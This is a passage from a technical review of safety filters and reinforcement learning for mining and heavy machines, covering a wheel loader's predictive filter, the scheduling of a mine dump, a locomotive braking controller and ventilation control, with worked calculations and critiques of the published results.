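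All three versions also penalize abrupt changes in the commands. The filter may therefore smooth a plan that was already safe, so it does not always make the smallest possible change.

### The test between the walls

On the real loader, Roullier and colleagues used the third version in a production cycle through narrow corridors. They deliberately planned the path too close to the edge of one corridor, 0.75 metres from the walls. The loader is 3.01 metres wide, so if its middle had followed the path exactly, its side would have been about 0.76 metres inside a wall. The filter kept the middle of the loader at least 2.04 metres from the walls, leaving a gap of about half a metre, and then brought the loader back to its path.

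This is good evidence that the complete system can run on a real heavy machine and correct a dangerous path in time. But Roullier and colleagues report only one cycle with the filter, which gives almost no information about how often the system would fail.

It is also unclear whether the proof covers the constraint that the loader obeyed in this test, because Roullier and colleagues do not explain how the filter represented the corridor walls. The clearance formula uses circles, and a circle around a body 3 metres wide and 4 metres long has a radius of 2.5 metres. A filter using that circle would normally reject a position only 2.04 metres from a wall.

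### What could break the guarantee

The proof holds only while the model mismatch stays within a margin μ. Roullier and colleagues used the model to predict the rest of the plan and a complete stop from each measured state in recorded runs. They then set μ to the largest distance between a predicted and a measured position. They do not report the value of μ.

Future errors can exceed the largest error recorded so far. If 1,000 recorded manoeuvres and the next one were independent and took place under the same conditions, the next error would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of being larger than any recorded. A loader that made 100 manoeuvres per shift would exceed the recorded maximum about once every ten shifts. Most of these errors would be harmless, because a collision also requires an obstacle nearby in the direction of the error.

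A change in conditions is more serious, because the errors can then be larger than any in the recordings. The model assumes flat ground, and the overshoot on the slope shows what can happen when that assumption is wrong. Rain, worn brakes or a heavier load could also lengthen the stopping distance. The conditions in the recorded data should therefore help define the loader's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which an autonomous machine is allowed to work. A larger μ would give more protection, but adding half a metre on each side widens the corridor the loader needs by one metre.

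The stopping formula also makes no allowance for late commands. *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh estimates of the state, feasible corrections and a fallback for failed optimization among the requirements for a safety filter. On the loader, new commands arrived every 0.28 seconds on average, instead of the planned 0.25. One gap lasted 0.59 seconds, while the loader was slowly approaching its final position. At 2 metres per second, it would have travelled 0.68 metres further than planned in the extra 0.34 seconds.

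The filter also needs the obstacles' locations as input. The loader has no camera or laser scanner, so it cannot detect a person who walks into its path. Even with such a sensor, the current proof would not cover moving obstacles, because its third step assumes that a stored plan stays safe. That assumption may fail if someone steps in front of the loader.

If an unexpected disturbance pushed the loader inside the margin around an obstacle, every new plan would start with a violated constraint. The filter would find no solution, and the loader would follow its stored plan, stop, and stay there until someone moved it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, propose a way to recover. Their filter first calculates the smallest violation any plan can achieve, then permits only that much. They prove that, if the model is correct, this leads the system back to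 states where the ordinary filter works. They tested the method only in simulation, on a simple two-dimensional system and a vehicle.

### Barrier functions and reachability analysis

Two other kinds of filter avoid planning a whole route at every step. The first uses a control barrier function, which turns safety into a rule for the present moment. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, define a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. The controller must then satisfy

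ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly when the system is far from danger but not at all at the edge of the safe region, so a system that starts safe stays safe. A computer can very quickly find a command that satisfies this condition. Ames and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulations of cruise control and lane keeping.

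Suppose the loader is driving straight at a wall, h is the gap in metres and α(h) = 0.5h. The rule limits the speed to 3 metres per second at a gap of 6 metres and to 1 metre per second at 2 metres. If the loader is travelling at the limit when the gap is 6 metres, it must brake at 1.5 metres per second squared to stay within the limit. If it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it will break the rule even though it was obeying it a moment earlier. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, identify this as the main difficulty with barrier functions. The designer has to find an h that accounts for the machine's physical limits, which is hard for a complicated machine.

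Reachability analysis calculates in advance every state from which the machine may be unable to avoid danger. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) defines this set, the backward reachable tube, as the states from which a disturbance can force the system into failure within a given time, whatever the controller does. For a vehicle heading straight at a wall, with no disturbances and a given time long enough for it to stop, the tube contains the states where the gap is smaller than the braking distance v²/2a. The truck's stopping-distance rule is therefore a simple case of reachability analysis.

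The calculation becomes impractical for more complicated machines. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. The loader's state has seven independent variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed, acceleration, steering angle and steering speed. A grid with 50 values for each variable would have about 780 billion cells. The 2021 paper by Wabersich and Zeilinger puts the practical limit of such methods at three or four variables. The calculation also has to be repeated when an obstacle moves.

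A predictive filter is more practical for the loader because it checks only the present state and can take a new list of obstacles at every step. However, it can be unnecessarily cautious. Kim and colleagues point out that filters with a backup manoeuvre check a command by testing whether the backup would work, so they may override a policy that would have stayed safe on its own. Suppose the policy drives towards a wall and turns away after four seconds. The loader's plan ends after 3.75 seconds, when the loader is still facing the wall, so the filter intervenes unless there is room to stop.

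Some filters reduce this caution by choosing when the backup should begin. Model predictive shielding, a relative of the shields that block actions in grid worlds, tests whether one step of the policy followed by the backup is safe. Another method, gatekeeper, tries many switching times and keeps the latest safe one. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and it may do so in others.

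### A loader that balances on two wheels without a filter

Learned policies have also controlled heavy machines without a safety filter. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-tonne John Deere skid-steer loader to swing itself up onto its two front wheels, balance there and drive. All the trial and error took place in a simulator that included a neural network model of the machine's drive. Training the drive model on an hour and a half of recorded driving was enough to get a working balancing policy. Lorentz and colleagues randomly varied the arm position, centre of mass and inertia during training to help the policies cope with simulator errors.

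Mechanical parts provided the protection on the real machine. A bar with a roller at the back stopped it from tipping backwards, and wheels on the bucket protected the arm if the machine fell forwards. Lorentz and colleagues left these parts out of the simulator so that the policies could not learn to rely on them.

Training covered arm angles between 29° and 31°. In tests at 28° and 31°, all 23 attempts to swing up succeeded. At 34°, the bucket hit the ground in 3 of 14 attempts. Lorentz and colleagues attribute this to the higher arm, which increased the machine's inertia and made it harder to slow down. The policy had no measurement of the arm angle, so it could not adjust.

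A predictive safety filter might not have prevented these failures, because a model with the wrong arm angle would also have underestimated the inertia. It would also have needed a different fallback. When Lorentz and colleagues cut the commands to zero while the machine was balancing, it crashed down onto four wheels and rocked back and forth, so they had to train a separate policy to land it gently. The bar and the bucket wheels work even when the model is wrong, but they protect the machine, not a person standing next to it.

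## Scheduling bulldozers and trucks at a mine dump

Unlike the wheel loader, whose filter kept it clear of fixed obstacles, machines at a mine dump mainly have to avoid each other. A schedule can keep them apart by setting where and when each one works. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for automated scheduling of mining earthwork equipment*, Lu, You and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to schedule trucks and bulldozers this way. The policy explored only on computer-generated scheduling problems, and a rule check outside it delayed any work that would break the safety limits.

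Large mining machines have blind spots, and tired drivers do not always follow the rules. Lu and colleagues cite 528 mining deaths in the United States between 2008 and 2021. Violations of safety rules accounted for 83 of them, more than any other factor.

### The dump as a job shop

Lu and colleagues divide the dump into parallel strips called discharge lines. A truck drives to the end of a line, tips its load of waste soil and leaves. A bulldozer then drives in, pushes the soil into place and leaves.

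They treat this as a flexible job-shop problem, a standard problem in factory planning. Each job is a series of operations, and a planner can choose among several machines for each operation. At the dump, a job is all the work at the end of one line, and its operations are the visits by trucks and bulldozers. Every schedule has to follow four rules:

- A machine works on only one line at a time.
- A line has only one machine working on it at a time.
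- A machine finishes an operation once it has started.
- The operations on a line follow a fixed order.

These rules still allow two machines to work on neighbouring lines at the same time, or a bulldozer to enter a line while a truck is driving out. Lu and colleagues therefore add two safety limits. The adjacency rule forbids simultaneous work on neighbouring lines, and the gap rule requires a minimum time between one machine finishing on a line and the next starting there.

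The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. If Cᵢ is the time at which line i is finished, the scheduler minimizes the completion time

C_max = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

### Four lines worked by hand

Suppose four lines each need a 2-minute truck job, a 1-minute gap and a 3-minute bulldozer job, and the mine has enough machines for all of them. Without the adjacency rule, all four lines can run at once and finish in 6 minutes.

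With the rule, two neighbouring lines hold 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 10 minutes of work that cannot overlap, so no schedule can take less than 10 minutes. This one takes exactly 10:

| Minutes | Lines 1 and 3 | Lines 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Trucks unload | Empty |
| 2–4 | Empty | Trucks unload |
| 4–7 | Bulldozers push | Empty |
| 7–10 | Empty | Bulldozers push |

The gap rule doesn't lengthen this schedule, because work on neighbouring lines fills the time between the truck and the bulldozer. A planner who finished lines 1 and 3 before starting lines 2 and 4 would leave those gaps unused and need 12 minutes.

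The delay from the adjacency rule depends on how many machines the mine has. With four trucks and two bulldozers, the work would take 9 minutes even without the rule, because each bulldozer has to treat two lines and neither can start before minute 3. The rule adds only one minute. With four bulldozers, it adds four minutes, and two of the bulldozers are never needed.

The schedule also depends on a narrow definition of work that excludes trucks driving out. Between minutes 2 and 3, the trucks on lines 1 and 3 are still leaving while other trucks unload next to them. If the mine counted departing trucks as working, each pair of lines would have 12 minutes of work, and the best schedule would take 12 minutes.

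Lu and colleagues use a longer gap than the one in this example. Their algorithm requires the gap to exceed the duration of an operation, but they don't make clear whether they mean the earlier machine's operation or the later one's. In the example, the best schedule would take just over 10 minutes if the truck's job sets the gap and just over 11 if the bulldozer's does. Neither gap is based on how long a machine needs to get out. A truck takes 36 seconds to leave a 100-metre line at 10 km/h, however long it spent unloading.

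### What the policy learns and what the rules enforce

The state is the schedule so far, which records the line, operation, machine, start time and duration of everything already planned. In each action, the policy picks the next operation and then a machine to carry it out. Lu and colleagues do not give a formula for the reward at each step, but they train the policy to minimize the completion time.

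A graph neural network, designed for data made of linked items, processes the operations and the order they must follow. A simpler network processes the machines, which have no such links. Two more networks use the results to assign a probability to each possible operation and each possible machine. A version of PPO, one of the standard algorithms in the Safety Gym tests, trains the networks for both choices together. It makes an action more likely if the reward that follows is higher than a separate network predicted.

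The program applies the safety limits after the policy has chosen. It compares the new operation's start time with those already in the schedule. If the operation would break either limit, the program delays its start to a time that complies. It must repeat the check after each delay, because an operation that no longer overlaps with one neighbour may now overlap with the other.

This resembles a post-shield that changes only the timing of an action. It differs from a penalty and from action masking, which would remove the choice altogether. Waiting is the safe fallback, because a machine can always wait off the line until its neighbours have finished, so a permitted start time always exists. Delays tend to lengthen the schedule, which also gives the policy an incentive to avoid choices that cause long waits.

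An advantage of this arrangement is that a badly trained policy would produce a slow schedule, but one that still obeys both limits if the check is correct. *Storage Location Allocation and Crane Scheduling Optimization*, a study of automated warehouses, notes that learning-based schedulers do not inherently guarantee that a plan meets hard operational constraints. Lu and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred in the finished schedules, so the evidence for compliance is the algorithm's design.

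### Completion times and delays

Lu and colleagues generated random problems with 5, 10 or 20 machines. Most operations took 30 to 60 units of time, and a few fast machines needed only 20 to 30. The paper does not define the unit. The table shows the average completion time for each problem size and the total delay each safety limit caused.

| Machines | Lines | Completion time | Delay from adjacency rule | Delay from gap rule |
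|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 404 | 419 | 1,974 |
| 5 | 10 | 531 | 744 | 2,256 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,399 | 9,619 | 4,150 |
| 10 | 10 | 839 | 1,479 | 13,077 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,499 | 11,263 | 55,672 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,787 | 10,144 | 163,471 |

The delays grow much faster than the size of the problems, which supports the view that safety limits matter more at a busy dump. But the totals are hard to interpret as lost production, because they must count the same waiting time more than once. In the largest problem, they add up to about 174,000 units, almost five times the total time available to 20 machines in a schedule of 1,787 units. The split between the two limits is also uncertain, because the program checks the gap rule first, and an operation delayed by that rule may no longer clash with a neighbour.

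Lu and colleagues say the safety limits add a negligible amount to the completion time. These results cannot show that, because they include no completion times without the limits.

Another of their experiments suggests a larger drawback. They divided the dump into separate yards in one problem with 10 machines and 20 lines. The adjacency rule does not apply between lines in different yards.

| Yards | Lines in each yard | Completion time |
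|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,260 |
| 2 | 8, 12 | 1,243 |
| 3 | 8, 4, 8 | 1,141 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 1,126 |

Dividing the dump into four yards cut the completion time by 11 per cent, although it removed only three of the 19 pairs of neighbouring lines. Removing the rule altogether might save more. However, the savings were irregular, with the second, third and fourth yards saving 17, 102 and 15 units, and they come from a single problem. Some of the difference may reflect how good the learned schedules happened to be. Dividing a dump does not always help. In the four-line example, two yards with two lines each would still need 10 minutes.

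On a problem with 10 machines and 10 lines, the learned scheduler finished in 939 units, compared with 1,139 for first come, first served; 1,314 for a rule meant to reduce waiting; and 1,745 for a rule that favours the line with the most operations left. But these simple rules are weak baselines, and one problem is little evidence. Comparison with a conventional optimization program would be a harder test. Such a program solved the deterministic problems in SafeOR-Gym to optimality, and Lu and colleagues' problems are also deterministic, because the scheduler is given every operation's duration in advance.

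### The test at a mine in Inner Mongolia

Lu and colleagues also applied the method to a working lignite mine in Hulun Buir, Inner Mongolia, which can produce up to 35 million tonnes of coal a year. Its dump used two bulldozers and four trucks. They compared a schedule that observed the safety limits with one that did not, each with 60 operations.

The limits hardly changed how often each bulldozer worked, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the small number of bulldozers, but they spread work more evenly among the trucks. The busiest truck's operations fell from 12 to 9, while the least used truck's rose from 5 to 8. Lu and colleagues consider this fairer, but it does not directly affect safety.

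They describe this as a field test, but they report only properties of the two schedules. They give no completion times for either schedule, and no measurements of whether the machines kept to their start times or how close they came to one another. The test shows that the method can produce a plan for a real dump, but not whether the dump became safer or how much the limits reduced production.

The schedules suggest that bulldozers were the bottleneck. With the limits in force, the two bulldozers worked for 534 and 416 time units, while no truck worked for more than 268. The four-line example suggests that the adjacency rule adds little delay where bulldozers are the bottleneck, because the lines would often be waiting for a bulldozer anyway.

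### Dispatching trucks across the whole mine

The dump is only one stop on a truck's route. A dispatcher decides which shovel each empty truck goes to next, usually aiming to avoid truck queues and idle shovels. Khorasgani, Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Challenges of Applying Deep Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Dispatching*, asked why mines were not using deep reinforcement learning for this task.

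Khorasgani and colleagues considered lost production, rather than safety, the main obstacle to training by trial and error at a working mine. Even efficient algorithms needed hundreds or thousands of trial shifts, and 1,000 shifts of 12 hours would mean 500 days of poor production. Training in a simulator avoids that loss, but they doubted that simulators could reproduce weather, traffic jams and the behaviour of hundreds of human operators. Sending a truck to the wrong shovel as an experiment was not a significant hazard while people still drove the trucks, but the researchers added that safe exploration would have to be addressed as mines moved towards self-driving trucks.

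They also identified two difficulties that matter for safety limits. Trucks break down during a shift, but many multi-agent training methods assume a fixed number of agents. A new limit, such as a lower speed on a damaged road, may also require retraining that takes too long. Lu and colleagues' separate rule check helps with the second difficulty, because a mine could lengthen the gap without retraining the policy. Schedules would obey the longer gap immediately, although they might be slower than necessary.

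Results in simulation have since become quite strong. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Policy for Haul-Truck Dispatch* (2026) trained a dispatcher on a simulation of the Sungun copper mine in Iran, with 40 trucks, nine excavators and random breakdowns. The dispatcher raised production per truck cycle by about 17 per cent compared with a conventional priority rule. *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Negotiation in a Multi-Agent System for Truck Dispatching* (Herzog, Icarte-Ahumada and colleagues, 2026) used data from a Chilean copper mine to simulate trucks that negotiate with shovels for work. Trucks that learned from past negotiations moved 18 to 29 per cent more material per hour than trucks that did not.

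Both studies are about productivity. The reward in the Sungun study is

reward = T_max − T_cycle

where T_cycle is the time a truck takes to complete its round trip and T_max is a fixed upper reference. Nothing in it measures danger. This does little harm while the policy chooses only destinations, but a policy that also controlled speed would earn more by driving faster. The Sungun study states that its results do not validate the method for safety-critical use, and calls for field tests at several sites, tests of rare events and a formal hazard analysis.

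Safety limits are usually set outside the dispatcher. *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (2025) describes haul roads with speed limits such as 25 km/h, a ban on overtaking and signal lights at key intersections. It also notes that most mines still assign trucks to shovels in fixed proportions. Keeping the road rules separate is sensible because a bad dispatching decision then wastes time but doesn't allow a truck to drive dangerously. But the dispatcher still affects how often trucks meet. A designer could count meetings at busy intersections and limit the total, as in a constrained MDP.

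A speed limit, like the adjacency rule, reduces production most when it slows the bottleneck. On a 3-kilometre road, a truck takes 7.2 minutes at 25 km/h and 4.5 minutes at 40 km/h. In the Sungun simulation, however, adding trucks eventually did little to raise production, because the excavators could not load any faster and queues formed. In a fleet that large, slower trucks might simply spend less time queuing.

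Learning is also being applied to decisions closer to the safety rules. *Cooperative Right-of-Way Assignment for Autonomous Mining Trucks* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to decide the order in which driverless trucks pass through a mine's intersections. It reports simulations and use at a large mine in Inner Mongolia, but presents these as evidence of efficiency. Even with a good passing order, a truck told to wait depends on its brakes and on-board collision avoidance to stop.

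### Late machines, breakdowns and people on foot

A safe schedule protects people only if the machines follow it. In the 10-minute example, trucks enter lines 2 and 4 just as the trucks on lines 1 and 3 are due to finish. If the truck on line 1 finishes 30 seconds late and the next truck enters on schedule, the two work side by side for 30 seconds. The schedule has three such handovers, at minutes 2, 4 and 7. Adding a one-minute margin to each would extend the schedule from 10 to 13 minutes.

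It is safer to let a machine enter only after its neighbours report that they have finished. A late machine then delays work but does not break the adjacency rule. A breakdown can still stop much of the dump, because a truck stuck on line 2 also closes lines 1 and 3. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method plans a fixed schedule from the initial conditions and does not deal with changes like these.

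Other planners handle truck failures without reinforcement learning. *Risk-Tolerant On-Site Dispatch for Autonomous Mining Truck Fleets With Uncertain Failure Signs* (2026) covers trucks that show early signs of a fault. It makes a single plan that covers what to do whether the truck fails or keeps working, and reports successful field trials at an open-pit mine. *A dynamic truck scheduling framework for open pit mine production* (2026) revises the schedule after a fault. In a case study of a coal mine in Inner Mongolia, it cut the response time to faults by 55 per cent compared with traditional methods. Both address lost production. A stranded truck also creates a new hazard because mechanics may have to walk out to it.

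Lu and colleagues list the absence of people on foot as a limitation of their model, along with visibility, ground conditions and machines whose paths cross. Neither safety limit applies to a worker on foot, who has no start time or assigned line. The model also leaves out drivers who ignore the schedule, although Lu and colleagues cite deaths caused by rule-breaking as their motivation.

A scheduler can take people into account if it has information about where they are. *Balancing safety and efficiency in large-scale HRC*, a study of humans and robots working together, plans tasks using predictions of workers' uncertain positions. This reduced the average number of times a robot had to react to a possible collision from 44.6 to 17.9 and shortened the completion time by 12 per cent. At a dump, avoiding a collision in each of the remaining cases would depend on a truck or bulldozer detecting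 the person and stopping in time.

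## Underground locomotives, loaders and ventilation

In an underground mine, a random command could drive a locomotive into a miner, wedge a loader in a rock pile or let methane build up. Researchers have therefore trained locomotive, loader and ventilation controllers in simulators. Whether the results apply to a real mine depends on what each simulator leaves out and how much the controllers were then tested on real equipment.

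### A locomotive that can only brake

In *When Mining Electric Locomotives Meet Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained a controller for a small coal-mine locomotive, 1.8 metres long with a top speed of 2.83 metres per second. A locomotive cannot steer around a person or a fallen rock, so it has to brake in time. Li and colleagues measured a real locomotive to build their simulator, but they trained and tested the controller only in simulation.

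They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. After each action, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the best value available in the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α is 0.2 and the discount factor γ is 0.8. If the old estimate is 10, the reward is 5 and the best next value is 20, the new estimate is 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 16 − 10) = 12.2.

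The table has 16 states, such as "overspeed on curves" and "close to the vehicle in front on curves". The agent chooses a whole-number torque between −300 and 300 newton-metres (Nm) every hundredth of a second. The reward is the change in speed multiplied by a coefficient that varies by state. The formula has no term for the distance to an obstacle and no separate penalty for a collision.

The discount factor is very low for such short steps. A collision half a second away, which is 1.4 metres at top speed, counts for about one 70,000th of its full value. The agent therefore has almost no incentive to plan ahead for a stop. It can learn to brake only if the designer's states register the obstacle early enough and the reward in those states favours slowing down.

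### The torque limit and wet rails

The ±300 Nm range is a hard constraint on the command. Li and colleagues chose it after simulating several torques on a dry rail, with a friction coefficient of 0.4. At −388 Nm, the locomotive stopped and then began to move slowly backwards.

Wheels can slide even when the torque command is within its limit. A torque of 300 Nm on each axle, which is within the limit, produces a force of about 1,550 newtons at the rail with a wheel radius of 0.193 metres. With the listed axle load of 0.625 tonnes, a dry rail can supply about 2,450 newtons of grip, but a rail with a friction coefficient of 0.2 can supply only about 1,230, so the wheels would slide.

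Li and colleagues simulated braking at friction values for wet and dry rails and found that stopping took longer on the wet rail at high torques. But friction is not part of the agent's state, so the agent cannot choose a gentler torque when the rail is wet. The paper also does not report separate results for the learned policy on wet and dry rails.

According to the paper, friction on a lubricated rail can be as low as 0.05. At that friction, even with perfect braking on every wheel, a locomotive at top speed would need 8.2 metres to stop (v²/2μg, where v is speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration), but the simulation's safe gap was 5 metres. The simulated locomotive also pulled no wagons, whose weight would lengthen the stop.

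A second rule limits how much the torque can change from one step to the next. This makes the ride smoother but could delay an emergency stop. If the limit were 10 Nm per step, going from full drive to full braking would take 0.6 seconds, during which the locomotive could travel about 1.7 metres.

### Moving the random actions earlier

The agent explored with the ε-greedy strategy. Many designers reduce ε, the share of random actions, steadily during training. If x is the share of the 500 training episodes completed so far, and ε starts at 1 with a nominal final value of 0.01, the usual linear rule is

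ε = 0.99 × (1 − x)

Li and colleagues replaced the straight line with two quarter-circles:

ε = 0.99 × (0.5 + √(0.25 − x²)) in the first half of training

ε = 0.99 × (0.5 − √(0.25 − (1 − x)²)) in the second half

| Episode | Random actions, linear rule | Random actions, modified rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89% | 98% |
| 125 | 74% | 92% |
| 250 | 50% | 50% |
| 375 | 25% | 7% |
| 450 | 10% | 1% |

The modified rule explores more at the start and relies more on experience at the end. In the last 40 episodes, it earned about 24.3 per cent more reward than the linear rule.

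However, some of this gain may come from how Li and colleagues measured it. They compared rewards during training, when both agents were still exploring. Over the last 40 episodes, the linear rule chose about 4 per cent of actions at random, or four per second, while the modified rule chose about 0.2 per cent, or one every five seconds. A fair comparison of the two policies would switch off exploration in both.

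The modified rule would not make training on a real locomotive safer either. The two curves enclose the same area, so the agent takes the same number of random actions under both rules if all episodes have the same length. With 500 episodes of 45 seconds, that is about 1.1 million out of 2.25 million actions. Under the modified rule, the agent takes more of them early, when it has learned least.

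Faster convergence means that rewards stabilise sooner, but the resulting policy can still be unsafe. For example, if the reward favours speeding, a better learning algorithm will learn to speed sooner.

Li and colleagues also measured safety directly, as the smallest gap to the obstacle minus the required 5 metres. A negative value means the locomotive came too close. In the last 60 episodes, the modified rule improved this index by about 19 per cent. That could mean the smallest gap grew from 4 metres to 4.19, which would still break the limit. Li and colleagues rightly disregard results from the early episodes, when the agent often scored well only because it drove too slowly to get near the obstacle.

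The obstacle in the test moved at 0.01 metres per second, or 45 centimetres per episode, so it was more like a parked vehicle than a moving train. The simulator also left out the motor, gears and chain, which affect how quickly a command reaches the wheels. Some random torques crashed the simulation software, and the program discarded the resulting extreme rewards, so the agent learned little from its most violent commands. Li and colleagues state that their settings are for evaluating the algorithm, not for guiding real operation.

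### Filling a bucket from a rock pile

A load-haul-dump machine is a low-profile loader that scoops up blasted rock, carries it through a tunnel and tips it out. Backman, Lindmark and colleagues (2021) explain in *Continuous control of an underground loader using deep reinforcement learning* that these machines could already haul and dump automatically along recorded paths, but loading still relied on human operators. The loader has to push hard enough to fill the bucket without spinning its wheels or getting stuck, and each scoop changes the shape of the pile.

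Backman and colleagues simulated a 50-tonne Epiroc ST18 loader in a tunnel 9 metres wide. One agent used a depth camera to choose where to dig. Another adjusted the throttle, steering and bucket 16 times a second, using depth cameras, a laser scanner that measured distances in five directions, and sensors for the machine's motion and forces. Training took 30 million steps, equivalent to about 520 hours of continuous digging on a real machine.

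The second agent's reward at each step was

100 × C × W × P × (increase in bucket fill) − 0.000001 × (work done, in joules)

P is 1 at the chosen digging position and falls to 0 4 metres away. C is 0 if the loader touches a wall and 1 otherwise. W is 0 if a wheel spins and 1 otherwise. The agent also receives a bonus for finishing with a full bucket.

Backman and colleagues describe their reward as heavily penalising collisions and wheel spin, but these events only cancel the reward for filling the bucket at that moment. The bucket is not filling while the loader drives towards the pile, so touching a wall then carries no direct penalty. If material is falling out of the bucket, wheel spin even cancels the loss of reward for the spill. A separate penalty for each wall contact would avoid both problems.

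They tested three versions on 953 loadings each. A full bucket held about 17.5 tonnes.

| Version | Load (tonnes) | Tonnes per second | Energy (MJ) | Failed loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen position, energy penalty | 13.2 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1% |
| Random position, energy penalty | 13.1 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 1% |
| Random position, no energy penalty | 14.0 | 0.73 | 1.55 | 7% |

A loading failed if the machine did not break out of the pile within 48 seconds, usually because it was stuck with too large a load. The energy penalty subtracted only about one point per loading, while filling the bucket added about 75. Yet the penalty reduced failures from 7 to 1 per cent, because an agent that avoids wasted effort also tends to avoid getting stuck. The results do not include wall contacts or wheel spin, so they are evidence of productivity more than of safety.

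The simulated rock pile had uniform strength and density and contained no boulders. The simulator did not fully model the hydraulic circuit. Each episode ended when the bucket left the pile, so the agent could not learn to reverse and try again, as operators often do. Backman and colleagues acknowledge that the controller's response to boulders or unfamiliar obstacles is unpredictable.

*Autonomous loading of ore piles with Load-Haul-Dump machines using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested policies trained in a simulator on a real machine at one-fifth scale. The machine weighed about 121 kilograms, and its bucket held about 30 kilograms. The reward had ten parts, including a penalty for wheel drift. Hard limits on the controller's commands prevented the machine from reversing or lowering its boom while loading.

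The learned policies filled 71 to 94 per cent of the bucket and caused less wheel drift than a hand-written controller or a remote human operator. But they depended on an estimate of the pile's slope, and the machine got stuck when that estimate was too low. It was also not allowed to reverse, which an operator might do to get free.

This evidence comes from a real machine, but the hazards were much smaller than in a mine. A machine five times as long, with the same proportions, would weigh about 15 tonnes and, at the same speed, would hit a wall with 125 times the energy. The simulator did not model how rock flows or contacts the bucket, and the researchers left a full-scale test for later.

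### Full-size machines underground

Full-size loaders have filled their buckets automatically without reinforcement learning. In *Admittance Control for Robotic Loading*, Dobson, Marshall and Larsson tested a 14-tonne-capacity loader at an underground mine near Örebro, Sweden. Their controller adjusts the machine's movements according to the measured digging force. After tuning, it loaded 39 per cent more material in 61 per cent less time than manual operation.

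Backman and colleagues estimate that this controller moved rock about twice as fast as their simulated agent but used four times as much energy per tonne. They caution that the machines, the piles and possibly the definitions of loading time differed. A mine that needs automatic loading now has much stronger evidence for the field-tested controller.

A controller can also start by learning from a human example, which reduces how much it has to explore. Backman and colleagues cite an earlier wheel-loader controller that first imitated an expert operator and then used reinforcement learning to adapt to coarser gravel. After 40 loadings, it was filling the bucket 5 to 10 per cent more.

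More recent field trials have focused on driving. Luleå University of Technology's *Major step toward fully autonomous underground mining* (2026) describes tests of a full-size Epiroc MT42SG truck at a test mine in Kvarntorp, Sweden. The truck faced mixed traffic, blocked tunnels and simulated rockfalls, and a new path planner steered it around obstacles in tight spaces. The developers first tested the system in detailed simulations. The announcement does not mention reinforcement learning and gives no failure rates. Like the tests of the wheel loader that followed paths between walls, these driving tests do not show that a learned policy can dig safely.

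### A ventilation simulator built from an hour of data

Ventilation supplies oxygen, removes dust and dilutes methane, which can explode at concentrations of about 5 per cent in air. *Intelligent Mine Ventilation Systems* (2026) trained an agent to set the angle of a louvre that controls the airflow in one tunnel. The agent used a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. The state consisted of the concentrations of gas, dust, oxygen and carbon dioxide, and the agent could choose from 90 angles.

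The researchers built the simulator from measurements in a coal-mine tunnel in Ordos, Inner Mongolia. They trained another neural network to predict the four concentrations from their previous values and the louvre angle. The data consisted of 3,630 samples taken one second apart, or about an hour of operation. They trained the network on the first 3,000 samples and tested it on the last 630.

The network accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the test data, but air in a tunnel may change little in one second, so even a prediction of no change could score well. The test covered only the final ten and a half minutes of data. Small errors can accumulate when the agent uses the network for 100 steps in a row.

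An hour of data is unlikely to include a sudden release of gas. The network also has no input for coal cutting or gas emission, so it cannot predict a rise in methane before the sensors detect one. The researchers studied the louvre with a separate airflow model, in which they assumed steady flow and constant temperature and left out the effect of dust on the air.

During training, ε started at 0.9 and fell by 1 per cent per round until it reached 0.1 after about 219 of the 600 rounds. From then on, one action in ten was random. This schedule keeps the agent exploring, but in a working mine the agent would be choosing random louvre angles for hours.

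The reward penalises breaches of the gas and dust limits, but all 90 angles remain available however high the gas reading is. The penalty is a fixed 500 if gas exceeds 1 per cent or oxygen leaves the range from 19.5 to 23.5 per cent, 200 if carbon dioxide exceeds 5 per cent, and 100 if dust exceeds 1,000 milligrams per cubic metre. The carbon dioxide threshold is ten times the 0.5 per cent that workplace rules commonly allow over a working day.

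In simulator tests from five starting combinations of gas and dust, the finished policy reduced both. It did not control a real louvre, and a mine has many connected tunnels, where more air for one can mean less for another.

### Trading gas for electricity

The louvre agent's reward has no term for energy, but a mine would probably want one because ventilation fans use a lot of electricity. With that term added, a penalty can permit too much gas, as a simple example shows.

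Suppose the fans use 1,000 kilowatts and methane is at a limit of 0.8 per cent. If gas enters the tunnel at a constant rate, its concentration is inversely proportional to the airflow. The pressure needed to move air rises with the square of the airflow, so fan power rises with the cube of the airflow. Reducing the airflow by 10 per cent therefore raises methane to 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 per cent and cuts power to 0.9³ × 1,000 = 729 kilowatts.

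Let the controller earn 1 point for each kilowatt-hour saved and lose 10 points for each five-minute period above the gas limit. If it reduces the airflow for ten minutes and methane responds at once, the results are:

| Reduction in airflow | Methane | Energy saved (kWh) | Penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.84% | 23.8 | 20 | +3.8 |
| 10% | 0.89% | 45.2 | 20 | +25.2 |
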